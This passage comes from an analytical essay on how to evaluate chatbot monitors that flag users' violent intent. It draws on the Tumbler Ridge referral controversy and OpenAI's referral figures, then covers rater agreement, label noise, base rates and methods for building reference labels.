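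The messages in that account had not changed, so the two verdicts differ because the company changed its criteria. Such a change can look the same in the data as reviewers misreading a conversation, though it is a separate problem. Suppose that reviewers decide on 100 serious cases and would refer 5 under the old criteria and 20 under the new ones, including the same 5. If one reviewer uses the old criteria and another the new, they agree on 85 cases, but their positive agreement is only 2 × 5 / (5 + 20), or 0.40, even though neither has made a mistake. Likewise, a company that tests its monitor on decisions from before the change would be testing it against criteria the company no longer uses.

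In late February 2026, O'Leary wrote that the work with experts had begun "several months ago", so at least some of the revision probably came before the shooting. A company that loosens its referral criteria can apply the new ones to users it recently banned, but O'Leary does not mention such a check in the letter. If OpenAI had the new criteria by the autumn, rereading the June case could have led to a referral before the shooting.

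The letter also doesn't state how many other accounts would have met the new criteria for referral to the police. The change looks easy to defend if the number is a few dozen, but if it is many thousands, most of those users were probably never going to hurt anyone, and the police would have had trouble finding Van Rootselaar among them.

In court, OpenAI argues for a much narrower duty. It denies having the "special duty to warn" of a psychotherapist whose patient seriously threatens a readily identifiable person, according to a TechCrunch report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). The company's own criteria no longer require a user to name a target. These positions are consistent, since a company can choose to report more than the law requires. A court could decide that OpenAI had no duty to call the police without deciding whether its reviewers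 judged the risk well.

### Hindsight bias

People tend to think an event was more predictable once they know it happened. Psychologists call this hindsight bias, and it affects nearly every judgment of the June 2025 decision. Tom, for example, had to judge the warehouse novelist's line about checking the shift rota without knowing what the novelist would do. If the novelist then attacks the warehouse, the line will look like a confession, and readers will wonder how Tom could have missed it. The same line will look like careful research if the novel is published instead.

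OpenAI said it would now refer the account to the police, but it said so after it knew what the user had done, even if it wrote the new criteria before the shooting. The criteria still require judgment, and anyone applying them now will find it hard to set aside eight deaths. The plaintiffs' lawyers have the same problem when they read the messages, and so will the public. On December 8, 2026, a federal judge ordered the release of documents that quote the conversations, with limited redactions.

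A fairer test would mix these messages with those of similar users who harmed nobody, then ask reviewers who don't know the outcomes which users they would refer. Reviewers might recognise such a well-known case, but a company could run the test with less famous ones. The original decision would look like a clear mistake if reviewers picked out Van Rootselaar and few of the others. If they wanted to refer half the users, it would look more like a consequence of a threshold that spared many harmless people a police visit.

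### Why one case cannot give an error rate

The Tumbler Ridge case is one error, which isn't enough to calculate how often OpenAI's reviewers are wrong when they decline to refer a user to the police. We would also need to know how many referrals they declined and how many other errors they made. Suppose Van Rootselaar was the only user they declined to refer that year who attacked anyone. Their error rate would be 1 in 40 if they declined 40 referrals and 1 in 40,000 if they declined 40,000, and the news about the shooting would have been the same either way.

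Recall is just as uncertain. If the company also referred nine users who would otherwise have attacked someone, it caught nine out of ten would-be attackers, but if it referred none, it missed the only one. The case became public because it ended in a massacre, whereas a correct decision to leave a harmless user alone rarely makes the news. Needless referrals may also stay hidden unless the user complains publicly.

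The figures in OpenAI's defence also lack context. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting selectively from the conversations and says ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. Without the total number of prompts, these counts don't show how consistently the chatbot refused dangerous requests. They could also support a criticism of the monitoring, since software can count refusals and 1,800 to one person is a pattern. But a refusal is not a finding of dangerous intent. The judge's order mentions alleged requests for violent sexualised fantasies, so some refusals may have had little to do with planning an attack.

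The monitor found the first account, so a more sensitive monitor would not have changed the decision in June. Detection failed with the second account, which OpenAI did not connect with a user it had already banned. O'Leary promises in the letter to improve detection of returning users and to check periodically the thresholds at which the automated systems flag violence. Lower thresholds might catch more users like Van Rootselaar, but they would also give reviewers more to read. The Pulitzer Center article on OpenAI's review team already describes a "tiny group" going through millions of messages.

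### More than 200 referrals

In a post on October 30, 2026, OpenAI reported making more than 200 referrals in the third quarter. That is a little over two a day, from a service with hundreds of millions of users. According to Rijo, the post doesn't break this figure down by country or agency. It also doesn't include how many referrals concerned threats to specific people or how many led to arrests or charges.

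Without the number of flags and reviews, 200 referrals could reflect almost any level of caution. They might be half of 400 cases that staff investigated in depth, or 1% of 20,000. The number of false alarms is also missing. If the police confirmed a serious threat in 150 cases, the reviewers' judgment was good, but if they confirmed only 10, officers questioned about 190 people who were probably harmless, though some may have had plans that the police could not prove.

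Referral counts will also be hard to compare across quarters. If OpenAI reports 400 referrals for a later quarter, more users may have become dangerous, or the company may have gained users, improved its monitor or lowered its threshold. The Tumbler Ridge case shows that the threshold can change enough to reverse a decision about whether to refer an account.

The same post announced that ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation automatically when a user seems fixated on violence or on seriously harming someone. If this happens several times, OpenAI may pause the account, according to Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*. These measures may prevent some harm without involving the police. But a chat that ends automatically may never reach a reviewer, so nobody would check whether the software was right. OpenAI gave no figures for chats ended or accounts banned or paused, according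 to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). OpenAI's April description of the review process doesn't include how many appeals there were or how many succeeded.

The company publishes exact counts on other subjects. For the first half of 2026, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 146 government requests for the content of users' conversations, 620 for other user data and 28 emergency requests. Governments initiated these requests, so the counts don't show how often OpenAI contacts the police on its own initiative. The page also lists 126,597 reports of child exploitation to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which shows that OpenAI can count and publish its reports to outside bodies when it wants to or has to.

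### The farmer in Brazil

OpenAI's October post claims that its referrals are helping to disrupt "violent plots" and links to two news stories. One is about a cyberstalking case in Florida, and the other is about a 36-year-old farmer in Espírito Santo, Brazil. Rijo recounts the Brazilian case from a Kyrgyz news site that cites the BBC. Investigators accused the farmer of having used ChatGPT for about two months to discuss killing his son, who was eight, and attacking the police. OpenAI alerted the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The police held the man for 54 days and released him on August 13 with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son.

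His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. Those replies could change what his messages suggest about his intent. If ChatGPT had proposed a crime story and asked him what the father does next, his answers could look like a plan when read on their own. If it had urged him to get help and he had kept returning to the subject, the full conversation would look worse for him. Anyone who sees only his messages has less information about his intent than OpenAI's reviewers should have had.

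The arrest also doesn't confirm that the referral was correct. It shows that the authorities took the threat seriously, perhaps partly because a large technology company had reported it. If the man never harms his son, that won't show the referral was wrong, because the arrest may have stopped him.

If the police released the man on August 13 after 54 days, they arrested him around June 20. OpenAI must have made the referral before then, in the second quarter, so this case cannot be one of the 200 or more referrals it counted in the third. The case may still be a good example of what a referral can achieve, but it is not direct evidence of the quality of the third-quarter referrals.

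### Figures that outsiders would need

OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026, and to update it every six months. The company promises anonymised examples and "relevant data", but Rijo points out that it hasn't committed itself to particular figures. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the only people who examine these safety systems are the ones who make money from them. To judge how well the monitor and the reviewers perform, outsiders would need to know at least:

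- how many accounts the monitor scanned, and how many it flagged for violence
- how many flags reviewers read, upheld and dismissed
- how often two reviewers agreed when they judged the same case separately, with a figure for each of the four questions
- how many cases staff considered for referral, how many they referred, and how often managers overruled a recommendation
- when the criteria changed, and how many earlier decisions would have been different under the new ones
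- what the police found after each referral, including the cases in which they found no threat or never replied
- how many users appealed against a ban for violence, and how many succeeded
- how many users are known to have committed serious violence after reviewers decided against a referral, or without the monitor ever flagging them

A company could publish most of these figures as totals without identifying anyone. The last would always be incomplete, because flagged cases don't include the dangerous users whom the monitor missed. Even so, publishing the figures together would make it harder to mistake agreement for accuracy. The first Tumbler Ridge account would count as an upheld flag, but also as a referral that the company considered and declined, and as a case in which the user later killed people.

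## How unreliable labels limit the testing of a monitor

Even with all of those figures, outsiders would have to allow for reviewers' mistakes. If a reviewer wrongly dismisses a dangerous conversation, a monitor that correctly flagged it gets a lower score. Such mistakes put a ceiling on the score that even a perfect monitor could get, and this ceiling can be surprisingly low, especially when dangerous intent is rare.

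### From agreement to a ceiling

Nobody can look up how often reviewers judge intent correctly, but the rate at which they agree gives a clue. Suppose two raters answer a yes-or-no question. Each is right with probability a, and their errors are independent. They give the same label when both are right, with probability a², or when both are wrong, with probability (1 − a)²:

agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

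Solving for a gives:

a = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

If the raters agree on 82% of cases, the square root in the formula is √0.64, or 0.8, so each rater is right 90% of the time. (Two raters who are each right only 10% of the time would also agree on 82%, so the formula assumes raters do better than chance.) A perfect monitor would match each rater on 90% of cases and would seem wrong on the other 10%.

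If raters are each right 90% of the time and make errors independently, a majority vote of three is more accurate than one rater. The majority is right if all three are right, with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, or if exactly two are, with probability 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.243. A perfect monitor would therefore match the majority on 97.2% of cases.

| Agreement between two raters | Perfect monitor's match with one rater | Perfect monitor's match with a majority of three |
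|---|---|---|
| 60% | 72% | 81% |
| 70% | 82% | 91% |
| 82% | 90% | 97% |
| 90% | 95% | 99% |

The derivation also assumes that each case has one right answer and that the raters are equally accurate. If one rater were right on 98% of cases and the other on 83%, they would also agree on about 82%, and one could not tell from that figure which rater is better.

### The 90% match in *Intent Laundering*

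On safety, GPT-5.1 matched the majority of three experts 90% of the time, while pairs of experts agreed 82% of the time. Golchin and Wetter took this as a sign that the model can reliably stand in for experts. But a fourth expert, no better than the other three, would also match their majority more often than the experts match each other. By the formula, the fourth expert would match the majority on 0.9 × 0.972 + 0.1 × 0.028 = 87.8% of replies. Most of the model's apparent advantage therefore comes from comparing it with a majority rather than with individual experts. The remaining difference is about two replies out of 100, well within the margin of error.

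Another comparison needs no assumptions about the experts' errors. Three experts choosing between two labels either all agree or split two to one, so an average pairwise agreement of 82% on 100 replies means that they all agreed on 73 and split on 27. Two of the three were in the majority on each split reply, so the average expert matched the majority on 73 + 18 = 91 replies, one more than GPT-5.1. This comparison favours the experts, since each of them helped to form the majority. Together, the two comparisons suggest that the model is about as good as one expert at judging safety, but they don't show that it is better.

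The same experiment has stronger evidence for the model on whether the harmful details in a reply would work in the real world. Pairs of experts agreed on only 77.3% of replies, so the average expert matched the majority on 88.7%. GPT-5.1 matched it on 94%, even though the experts had the advantage that their own votes counted towards the majority.

*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) offers a way to compare people and models when nobody knows the right answers. The method doesn't require errors to be independent. The raters' average accuracy is at most about the square root of their average agreement, as long as one rater being right doesn't make another less likely to be right. The model's accuracy is at least as high as how often it agrees with the majority, if it is right on at least half of the cases the majority gets wrong.

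For safety, the experts' accuracy could be as high as 90.6% and the model's as low as 90%, so the bounds don't show that the model is better. For practicality, the model's lower bound of 94% is above the experts' upper bound of 87.9%, which favours the model. But with only 100 replies, the confidence score that Xu and colleagues recommend is below zero, so the sample is too small to certify even the practicality result.

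### Mistakes that raters share

Experts rarely make independent errors. Some cases are hard for everyone, and people with the same training may hold the same wrong belief. The table gives three ways in which three experts could agree on 82% of cases, with very different ceilings:

| How the experts make mistakes | Perfect monitor's match with one expert | Perfect monitor's match with the majority |
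|---|---|---|
| Independently and equally often on all cases | 90% | 97% |
| Independently, but only on the hardest 40% of cases | 86% | 89% |
| All together on 10% of cases, independently on the rest | 80% | 87% |

The published agreement figures are consistent with all of these possibilities. A model that matches the majority on 90% of cases would be well below the ceiling in the first row, about level with it in the second, and above it in the third, which is possible only if the model repeats some of the experts' mistakes.

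Suppose all three experts trust anyone who claims to be writing fiction, and this accounts for the 10% of cases they get wrong together. A monitor that makes the same mistake but is right about everything else would agree with the experts' majority label on 97% of cases, while a perfect monitor would agree on only 87%. A company that chose the higher-scoring monitor would therefore get the one that dangerous users can fool by claiming to be writing fiction.

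Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far the errors of language models overlap. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority of 100 human annotators. This formula gives the number of independent votes that a panel of k judges is worth:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation between their errors)

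The nine models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so their votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors overlap more. By a rougher estimate, ten human labels were equivalent to between four and six independent votes, so people's errors overlap less than models' errors, but still too much for the simple derivation to hold. The experiment can't detect mistakes that most of the 100 people shared, because Kohli treated the majority human label as correct.

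### When dangerous conversations are rare

The derivation assumes that a rater is equally accurate on dangerous and harmless conversations. In real traffic, the two rates need separate treatment, because there are so many more harmless conversations to get wrong. Suppose a reviewer recognises 80% of dangerous conversations and correctly clears 99% of harmless ones. The table compares a perfect monitor's scores against this reviewer's labels in ordinary traffic and in a balanced test set:

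| | 1,000,000 conversations, 1,000 dangerous | 1,000 conversations, 500 dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous conversations the reviewer flags | 800 | 400 |
| Harmless conversations the reviewer flags | 9,990 | 5 |
| Conversations the perfect monitor flags | 1,000 | 500 |
| Perfect monitor's measured precision | 80% | 80% |
| Perfect monitor's measured recall | 7.4% | 98.8% |

In ordinary traffic, the reviewer flags 10,790 conversations, and the monitor flags only 800 of them. Judged by the reviewer's labels, the monitor seems to miss more than nine in ten dangerous conversations, although it misses none. Its measured precision is also wrong, because the reviewer dismissed 200 dangerous conversations that the monitor flagged.

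A monitor that copied this reviewer would have perfect measured precision and recall, even though more than 92% of its flags would be false alarms and it would miss 200 dangerous users. If engineers keep adjusting a monitor to raise its score against such labels, they will train it to repeat the reviewer's mistakes.

For a perfect monitor's measured recall to reach 80%, the reviewer would have to correctly clear 99.98% of harmless conversations. Adding reviewers is a more realistic way to raise measured recall. If three equally good reviewers read everything and made independent errors, their majority would recognise 896 dangerous conversations and wrongly flag about 298 harmless ones. The perfect monitor's measured recall would then rise from 7.4% to 75%. But if one in ten of each reviewer's false alarms were shared by all three, it would rise to only about 42%.

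Low measured precision can also come from a low base rate, as with the violence risk tools. *Assessing the Risk of Violence* (Mossman, 2000) describes a hypothetical metal detector that sounds for 99.9% of armed passengers and stays silent for 90% of unarmed ones. If one passenger in 1,000 is armed, 99% of its alarms are false. Airport technicians can measure a detector's error rates because they know which test passengers they gave a gun. A safety team that depends on its reviewers' labels can't easily tell whether low measured precision comes from the monitor's errors, the rarity of danger or the reviewers' errors.

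### Correcting for known errors

Someone who knows how often reviewers are wrong can work backwards from their labels. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a correction for known annotator error rates. For a monitor's precision, it comes down to:

true precision = (share of flags upheld − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Here the detection rate is the share of dangerous conversations that reviewers label dangerous, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless ones that they label dangerous.

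Suppose reviewers have a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, and they uphold 18 of a monitor's 100 flags. The monitor's true precision is then (0.18 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or 10%. But it would be about 15% if the reviewers' false-alarm rate were 5%, and 4% if that rate were 15%. The correction also assumes that reviewers' mistakes are independent of the monitor's, which is false if reviewers have seen the monitor's verdict and tend to follow it.

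The same formula can estimate how many dangerous conversations there are in a million, but only if the company knows the error rates very precisely. The reviewer in the table flagged 1.079% of conversations. If the company knows the false-alarm rate is exactly 1.0%, the formula correctly gives 1,000 dangerous conversations. If the company believes the rate is 0.9%, the formula gives about 2,260, and at 1.1% it gives a negative number. To tell these rates apart reliably, the company would need tens of thousands of conversations it was certain were harmless.

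### Dangerous conversations that nobody reviewed

Even perfect reviewers can't measure recall if they read only flagged conversations. Suppose a monitor flags 1,000 conversations and 400 are truly dangerous. Its recall is 80% if it missed 100 other dangerous conversations and 10% if it missed 3,600, but reviewers see the same 1,000 conversations in both cases.

Suppose reviewers also read a random sample of 10,000 out of ten million unflagged conversations and find nothing dangerous. If the true share of dangerous conversations is p, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)^10,000. This falls to 5% when p is 0.03%, which is therefore the 95% upper bound. Dividing 3 by the sample size is a quick way to get this figure. The ten million could still contain up to 3,000 dangerous conversations. Since the monitor found 400, its recall could be anywhere from 12% to 100%.

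Lowering the upper bound to 100 missed conversations would require a sample of 300,000 with none dangerous. At five minutes each, reading them would take 25,000 hours. Reviewers' mistakes make the problem worse. If they recognise only 80% of dangerous conversations, finding none in a sample of 10,000 gives an upper bound of about 3,750 missed conversations. A reviewer who clears 99% of harmless conversations would also wrongly flag about 100 of the 10,000, and a more expert reviewer would have to check those before anyone could conclude that the sample contained nothing dangerous.

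A company can save effort by reading more of the conversations that the monitor scored just below the threshold, as long as it weights the results from each group by the group's size. Suppose 100,000 of the ten million conversations are just below the threshold. Reviewers read 5,000 of these and find 10 dangerous ones, then read 5,000 of the remaining 9.9 million and find none. If they treated everything they read as one random sample, they would estimate that 0.1% of all conversations are dangerous, or 10,000. The correct estimate is 10 / 5,000 × 100,000, or 200.

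*A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026) reports the same problem in an experiment where people checked an LLM's ratings of images. The researchers chose equal numbers of images at each of the LLM's scores. Without weighting, their estimate of the LLM's bias in one condition would have been off by more than 0.38 points.

Weighting doesn't solve the problem of low-scoring conversations. Even if no dangerous conversations are found in a sample of 5,000 of them, there could still be almost 6,000 among the remaining 9.9 million. These would be the ones the monitor scored as least suspicious, perhaps because their users were calm and careful.

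### The ceiling for ratings on a scale

When raters give scores, random disagreement lowers the correlation between their ratings and anything else. Statisticians can correct for this:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of ratings × reliability of outcome measure)

The two Toronto coders in the study by Webster and colleagues had an ICC of 0.72. Even if their underlying judgments had predicted later behaviour perfectly, and the researchers had measured that behaviour perfectly, the observed correlation could have reached only √0.72, or 0.85. Dividing the actual correlations of 0.23 and 0.18 by 0.85 raises them only to 0.27 and 0.21, so disagreement between the coders explains little of why the correlations were weak.

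Poor records of later violence could explain more. For the first coder's true correlation to have been 0.50, the outcome measure would need a reliability of about 0.29. That would be very low but possible, since so much violence never reaches the police. The formula also cannot account for misleading impressions that both coders shared, which would raise their reliability.

The ceiling is much lower when raters disagree more. In the study by Jafari and colleagues, the three psychiatrists who rated chatbot replies had a single-rater ICC of 0.27. Even a monitor that captured exactly what their ratings had in common would correlate at only about 0.52 with one psychiatrist's ratings and about 0.73 with the average of all three. A company that saw a correlation of 0.50 with one psychiatrist might reject the monitor as mediocre, even though that is close to the 0.52 limit.

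### Human agreement as a hard limit

Some models have done better than the rate at which people agree with one another, although researchers often assume this is impossible. Boguslav and Cohen, in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, found six papers with 20 systems that had outperformed human agreement, including one for detecting lies in real trials, a task on which people agreed barely more than chance would produce. They also looked for the source of the assumption with the help of a professional literature search service and found none.

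The 20 systems came from a search for exceptions, so they don't show how common this is. Researchers in this field also usually compare a system's F1 score with the annotators' kappa, which can make the system look better than it is. For example, the two reviewers of the balanced set of 200 conversations had a kappa of 0.50 but an F1 score of 0.75 with each other. A third reviewer just like them would also have an F1 score of 0.75 with either, and would seem to beat them if that score were compared with their kappa.

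But arithmetic alone refutes the strict version of the belief. Two raters who agree with each other on 82% of cases can each agree with a perfect monitor on 90%, and two coders with a reliability of 0.72 can each correlate with a perfect monitor at 0.85. People agree less with each other than with a perfect monitor because the monitor adds no mistakes of its own.

A monitor doesn't have to be perfect to agree with human reviewers more than they agree with each other. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, simulated two annotators who applied the same rule but often made random errors. The researchers trained a simple model on both annotators' labels and tested it on new items. The annotators' kappa with each other was only 0.16, but the model's average kappa with them was about 0.35, because training averaged out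 much of the noise. When one annotator was stricter than the other, the model's advantage grew because it learned a compromise between them.

In the simulations, the annotators sometimes agreed with each other more than with the model when they were fairly consistent and also used a second fact that was hidden from it. A monitor that sees only one conversation would have the same disadvantage if the reviewers could also read the user's history. The simulations measured how well the model predicted the annotators' labels, so a model that agreed with the annotators more than they agreed with each other could still make the mistakes they shared.

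*A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* gives a recent real example in its section "A human ceiling". Four people rated the 168 images, and the average weighted kappa between pairs of them was 0.53. The LLM's kappa with their majority was 0.73, but the higher figure could reflect better judgment, the advantage of being compared with a majority, or both. In the paper's fairer comparison, each person's ratings correlated with the average of the other three at 0.59 to 0.66, while the LLM's correlated with the average of all four at 0.70. The average of four is slightly less noisy, which favors the LLM, but the LLM still predicted the group's ratings at least about as well as another person did.

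The belief may have begun as a more careful claim about measurement. Boguslav and Cohen quote Resnik and Lin, who write that human agreement limits "our ability to measure automated performance". Another paper they quote turns this into a limit on "the accuracy of any classifier". Resnik and Lin's claim is largely right, at least when people's labels are the only evidence.

Suppose one monitor is right on 95% of conversations and another on 99%. Scored against a reviewer who is right on 90%, they would match the reviewer on 86.0% and 89.2%, so the gap shrinks from 4 points to 3.2. To detect the difference by testing both monitors on the same conversations, a company would need about one and a half times as many conversations as with perfect labels. If reviewers agreed with each other on only 60% of cases, it would need about five times as many. Testing on more conversations can make up for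 random errors, but not for mistakes that reviewers share. To correct those, the company needs evidence from outside the reviewers' judgments.

### Validation without agreed labels

Most of the calculations so far assume that every conversation has one correct label. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for cases with several reasonable answers. Raters mark every answer they could defend instead of choosing one. Ines and Tom chose different answers about the warehouse novelist's intent, but each might have accepted both "possible" and "absent". Their labels would then overlap, and a monitor would not lose points for giving either answer. These labels record which readings the text supports, but they don't establish what the user actually wants.

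Guerdan and colleagues tested five LLMs on a dataset of online comments in which one of the raters' options effectively meant "not toxic or hard to say". They had to assume how often someone who chose it would also have accepted "toxic". When they assumed 20% or less, the LLM that scored highest on ordinary agreement measures was the best one. When they assumed 30%, the highest-scoring LLM agreed with people's decisions on 55% of comments, while another would have agreed on 84%. A company that forces reviewers to answer yes or no has the same problem and may not know what its reviewers mean by "no".

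Their simulations suggest that letting raters answer "maybe" is an inexpensive remedy. With that option, one rating per item was as useful for choosing an LLM as three ratings without it. Forcing raters to choose also had more effect on which LLM came out best than random human errors did, because such errors affect every LLM's score in much the same way. But the errors did distort estimates of how common toxic comments were.

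Noisy labels can therefore be good enough to show which of two monitors is better, even if they are too poor to estimate either one's precision or recall. Similarly, Piot and colleagues found that labels from small LLMs matched people's judgments of individual messages poorly but ranked hate speech classifiers in much the same order as human labels did. The main danger is that a monitor that makes the same mistakes as the raters, like the one that treated every novelist as harmless, can rank above a better monitor.

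Other methods try to infer the truth from the pattern of agreement. The best known, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979, estimates each rater's error rates and the most likely labels together. In Kohli's main experiment, it was right on 70.7% of items, compared with 72.0% for a simple majority vote, probably because it treated shared errors as evidence of accuracy. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) instead estimates how reliable a panel's decision is on a single item, using variation between judges and between slightly altered versions of the task. This could help a company find unstable verdicts to send to reviewers, but a stable verdict can still be wrong.

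A company that can obtain a small set of trusted labels can combine them with a monitor's labels on a much larger set. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses the small set to learn an LLM judge's error rates and corrects the judge's results on the large one. But Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that no such correction can reduce the number of trusted labels needed by more than half if the judge is no more capable than the model under test.

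The error rates also have to hold for the conversations in the large set. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) warns that researchers can't generally apply a judge's error rates for one AI agent to another, because those rates can depend on what the judge reads. Similarly, a monitor's error rates on short prompts may not hold for a user's three weeks of work on a novel, and last year's rates may not hold once users have learned what triggers a flag. The paper recommends auditing random samples in which every item has a known chance of selection. A safety team that follows this advice would have to keep reading unflagged conversations for as long as it uses the monitor.

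## How to build reference labels for intent

Since a larger sample doesn't remove the mistakes that reviewers share, a company that tests a monitor for dangerous intent has to think about where its labels come from. It has five main options:

- experts who rate conversations independently and then settle their differences
- an LLM that applies a detailed written definition
- conversations whose authors received a purpose in advance
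- later events, such as a confirmed plot
- the full spread of many people's ratings

None of these is good enough alone, but they fail in different ways, so a company can use one to check another.

### Independent ratings and adjudication

Usually, two or more experts read and label the same conversation without seeing each other's labels. In the next step, called adjudication, they settle any disagreement by discussion, or a more experienced person decides.

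MIT's AI Incident Tracker, which uses an LLM to classify reports of harm involving AI, built a small set of labels this way. Its *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes how two reviewers classified 10 incidents under five schemes, using the same instructions as the LLMs and no outside information. Their weighted kappa was only 0.31 for severity of harm and 0.56 for risk level under the EU AI Act. The reviewers then agreed on one label for each rating, and the project scored eight LLMs against these labels.

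Four of the eight models agreed with the consensus on the AI Act level less often than chance would predict. The project had Claude Opus 4.6 study the models' reasoning and propose five clarifications to the instructions. With all five, Opus matched or exceeded the reviewers' agreement with each other on every scheme. But the project wrote and tested the clarifications on the same 10 incidents, and on three of the schemes one incident changes percent agreement by ten points. The project plans to hold back a set of human-reviewed incidents for later checks.

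Adjudication works best when one reviewer has overlooked something, such as a remark in the second week of a long conversation. If two experts each label 90 of 100 conversations correctly and make independent errors, they disagree on 18 on average, and resolving those disagreements correctly leaves an average of 1 wrong label.

The main objection to adjudication, as with double review in content moderation, is that the adjudicator never sees the conversations that both experts got wrong. Discussion can also favour the more senior or confident person, and the final label doesn't show that anyone had doubts.

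A company can reduce these problems by keeping the original ratings and sending the adjudicator a random sample of agreed cases too. It can also ask each expert to write a sentence describing the user's apparent goal before any discussion, as the students did for the AIMS dataset. Ferrao and colleagues compared these sentences using an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, with a maximum of 1. Different students' sentences averaged 0.62 when compared with each other, while a small Llama model's sentences averaged 0.50 when compared with the students'. Such sentences help an adjudicator tell whether two experts understood the user differently or only used different thresholds for calling intent dangerous.

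Adjudication can't supply facts that the conversation lacks, so "cannot tell" has to be a permissible final label.

### A written definition applied by an LLM

Cisco's method moves most human work from labelling conversations to deciding what a label means. For each category, Berlin and Swanda combine the public description, the human reviewers' workbook and the instructions in the company's software into one long document. Where these contradict each other, the team debates and writes down a ruling. Under the harassment definition, for example, a model may flag a conversation only if it involves a real target, hostile personal intent and targeting behaviour.

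The separate labels for intent and content give four possible results:

| | Harmful content | No harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful intent | The user tried to cause or obtain harm, and harmful material appeared | The user tried, but the chatbot refused |
| No harmful intent | Harmful material appeared after an innocent request | Nothing harmful happened |

If a forum thread contains abuse of a real person, a user who asks for a summary of it may get harmful content without wanting it. A single "harmful" label would not distinguish this user from someone who asked for abuse, so a team looking for dangerous users would get false alarms.

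Berlin and Swanda improve each definition in a loop:

1. Models from different vendors use the definition to label 200 to 300 conversations.
2. An AI agent traces their disagreements to particular sections of the definition and drafts changes.
3. A person accepts, edits or rejects each change.
4. The models label the same conversations again, to check that the changes resolved the disagreements without causing new ones.

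One ruling from this loop is that a user who supplies a threat and asks the chatbot to refine it has harmful intent. Another is that a threat quoted in order to report or moderate it is not harmful content. Most of the suggested changes were sound, but the reviewers had to correct or discard a minority that conflicted with earlier rulings.

The method works best on the policy question, because a company has the authority to decide what its own rule means. But it can make labels consistent without making them correct, which is a serious problem for intent. Suppose a definition stated that fiction without a real target never shows intent. Every model would then clear the warehouse novelist, whatever the user was planning. The loop would not reveal the error, because it starts from disagreements and there would be none. Something similar happened when the models using Cisco's first harassment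 definition missed 23 cases that all four annotators had flagged.

The method's consistent errors are easier to correct than scattered ones, because a single new ruling fixes every case of the same type. But someone has to find the error first, and that takes evidence from outside the loop. A company could have people label a sample using their own judgment, without the definition, and then examine the cases where all the people disagree with all the models. Berlin and Swanda accept that disagreement between models may not be enough to reveal rare cases. Without an outside check, their method gives good labels for what the company's rule covers but only provisional labels for what a user wants.

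### Testing whether an LLM can replace an annotator

A company may also want evidence that an LLM's labels are as useful as another person's. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a statistical test for this that needs at least three human annotators and usually 50 to 100 items. The researcher leaves out each annotator in turn and checks, item by item, whether the LLM or that person agrees better with the others. Ties count for both. The LLM passes if it does well enough against at least half of the annotators.

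"Well enough" includes an allowance because an LLM is cheaper than a human rater. Suppose that Ines, Tom and a third rater label 100 conversations, and the researcher leaves out Tom. The LLM does at least as well as Tom on 88 conversations, and Tom does at least as well as the LLM on 84. Calderon and colleagues suggest an allowance of 0.20 when the human raters are experts, so the LLM's 0.88 only has to be significantly higher than 0.64 (0.84 − 0.20), which it is. With no allowance, the difference between 0.88 and 0.84 would not be significant. An allowance of 0.20 is generous for a system that may send police to someone's home, so a safety team should probably set it at or near zero.

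The test requires the same annotators to label many of the same items, which is difficult for a review team that works in shifts. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the LLM's label, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. *AltRA-Test* allows disagreement to grow by a tenth, so if the human labels have an alpha of 0.50, the LLM passes only if alpha almost certainly stays above 0.45.

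Omar and colleagues tested 18 LLMs on 20 datasets. With the standard instructions, 71 of 201 model-dataset pairings passed, and whether a pairing passed depended more on the dataset than on the model. One image dataset had known answers, so the researchers could check the test itself. Nine combinations of model and instructions were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

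Both tests have limits that matter for dangerous intent:

- An LLM that gives every item the most common label can pass the original test when labels are very uneven. Calderon and colleagues correct for this by giving rare labels more weight. But if only one of 100 conversations is dangerous, their formula makes the sample worth only about four equally weighted conversations. With ten dangerous ones, it is worth 36. The sample therefore needs many more dangerous conversations than ordinary traffic contains.
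- A pass means little when people barely agree. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, an LLM that answered at random began to pass when alpha fell below 0.1, so they recommend using their test only when alpha is at least 0.2. The psychiatrists who rated chatbot replies in the study by Jafari and colleagues, with an alpha of 0.15, would not have qualified.
- Neither test can detect mistakes that the LLM shares with the annotators. Calderon and colleagues prove that the best possible score in their test goes to a model that always predicts the majority label. A monitor that knew each user's real intent would do worse wherever the majority was wrong.

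A pass therefore supports using an LLM in place of one more rater from the same group, but it does not show that the group is right about intent.

### Conversations with an assigned purpose

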